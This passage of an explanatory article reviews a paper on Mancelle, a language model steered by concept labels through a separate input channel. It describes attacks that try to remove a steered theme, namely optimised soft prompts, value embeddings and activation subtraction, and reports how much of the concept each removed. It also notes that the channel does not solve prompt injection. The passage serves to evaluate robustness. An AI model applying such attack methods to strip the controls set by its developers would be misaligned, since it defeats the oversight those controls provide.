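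In the test above, the unrestricted attack controlled only part of Mancelle's input for each token. Most language models look up one list of numbers per token, but Mancelle looks up 15: an input embedding, and 14 value embeddings that go directly into every other layer. The optimiser chose only the input embedding, and software estimated the matching value embeddings from similar real tokens. When the optimiser could choose all 15, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, and most of the steering was gone.

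This matters less when the attacker is typing into a chat window. More than a third of the numbers in the optimised value embeddings lay outside the range of any real token. When the team replaced each mixture in the mixture-based soft prompts with its most heavily weighted real token, the attack removed almost nothing. A person who can insert arbitrary numbers into the network can presumably also set the label, so they would have little reason to attack it.

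Another attack subtracts the concept from the decoder's activations during generation. The separate channel gives no special protection against an attacker with this kind of access to the network. At strengths that left the text reasonably fluent, the attack removed up to 39% of Conditioning's concept score, compared with at most 11% for prompting Qwen and 17% for prompting SmolLM3.

### A matched comparison at 400 million parameters

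Pythia was trained on different text from Mancelle, so the comparison between the large models mixes the effects of the data and the method. To separate them, Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-400M and two models without an encoder on the same documents. One control had about as many total parameters as Mancelle-400M, and the other had the same decoder as Mancelle-400M, for a total of 286 million parameters.

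Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 with Conditioning. The best score on the control models was 0.93, among methods that left their text fluent. After each of the four attacks with prompts or soft prompts, Conditioning still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and no method scored above 0.83 on the control model of matching size.

That is good evidence that Mancelle's design allows stronger steering. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because the controls' scores, which were low to begin with, fell by about the same proportion as Mancelle's.

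The controls also seem to have lacked some useful training. They were trained on the themed conversations, but apparently without the concept in the prompt, so the odd metaphors in the replies came with no explanation. At the larger size, a further round of training with the concept in the prompt raised Pythia's score from 0.45 to 1.61, but the small controls did not get this round.

Another informative control at either size would have been a model pretrained on the same labels as ordinary tokens in the text, much as Korbak and colleagues placed a token before each sentence. Mancelle differs from the Pythia versions in two ways, since it receives its labels during pretraining and through a separate input. This control would show whether the separate input is needed or whether early labels are enough.

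### Lost ability and the cost of labelling

Mancelle-3B scored 0.317 on a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, slightly below the fine-tuned Pythia's 0.338. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 35.0% and Pythia scored 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues blame the repetition of Mancelle-3B's 53.8 billion training tokens, which it went through nearly ten times.

The smaller models' results give some reason to doubt this. Mancelle-400M scored 0.154, compared with 0.221 and 0.213 for its two controls, which trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. Its MMLU score of 20.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing, while the controls got 30.0% and 29.0%. All three models repeated the same text, so repetition can't explain the gap. Answer format may explain part of it, since early versions of Mancelle-3B often gave the right answer in words when the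 test required a letter, and the team had to add special training data. But the labels or the encoder may also reduce ability, at least in small models.

Repeating the data limited the computation needed for labelling. Labelling 53.8 billion tokens took 5 to 10% of the computing budget, and the compressed result filled 2.7 terabytes. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling a dataset large enough to train on without repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

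As with the labels of Korbak and colleagues, that share should be smaller for a larger model if the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma can still do the labelling. Someone replying in the LessWrong discussion of their work suggested another way to reduce it, by distilling the labeller into a smaller, faster model. Nobody has yet shown that either labeller would produce labels good enough to steer a much more capable model.

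### Keeping a theme and refusing a request

All of these attacks are designed to make the model drop a theme, such as mortgages or ecology, rather than give harmful instructions. "Robust control" in the paper's title therefore means that a chosen concept persists, and the results don't show whether Mancelle would refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

To use the channel for refusals, a developer would need a label that produces them. The 844 units describe the content of educational web pages and may not include one for declining to help. The developer could instead steer the model away from a dangerous subject. Castillo and colleagues found that reversing a concept's label reduces the concept, although they tested this only without an attacker. Describing in words what to avoid moved the model towards the concept instead.

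A permanent label against weapons would also interfere with a history lesson about the First World War. If the label depends on the request, something has to read the request and choose the label, and an attacker can try to fool whatever reads it. The separate input protects a label once it is chosen but doesn't help choose it.

The channel also does not solve prompt injection, because it carries subjects and themes, while a developer's instruction to summarise a web page is still in the same text as the page. Mancelle would need something like ASIDE's rotation or StruQ's training to distinguish the instruction from the page.

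The tests were also short, each with a single user message and a reply of at most 128 tokens, or about two segments. Part of the paper's motivation is that models drift from their intended behaviour over long conversations, so a test over many turns would be an obvious next step. The paper is dated 25 November 2026, and no other group appears to have published a replication or response.

### Training stages

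Mancelle has two training stages, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two Pythia versions with themed conversations have three because they were fine-tuned twice, but a developer could probably merge those two runs. Neither Mancelle nor Pythia had preference training, so the comparison can't show whether labels could replace it.

Mancelle's fine-tuning includes 361,000 conversations written specifically to make it respond to labels, although Castillo and colleagues describe their approach as "mixing alignment into the batter" instead of adding it later as icing. The paper has no attack results for a version without these conversations, so it is unclear how much of the control comes from pretraining alone.
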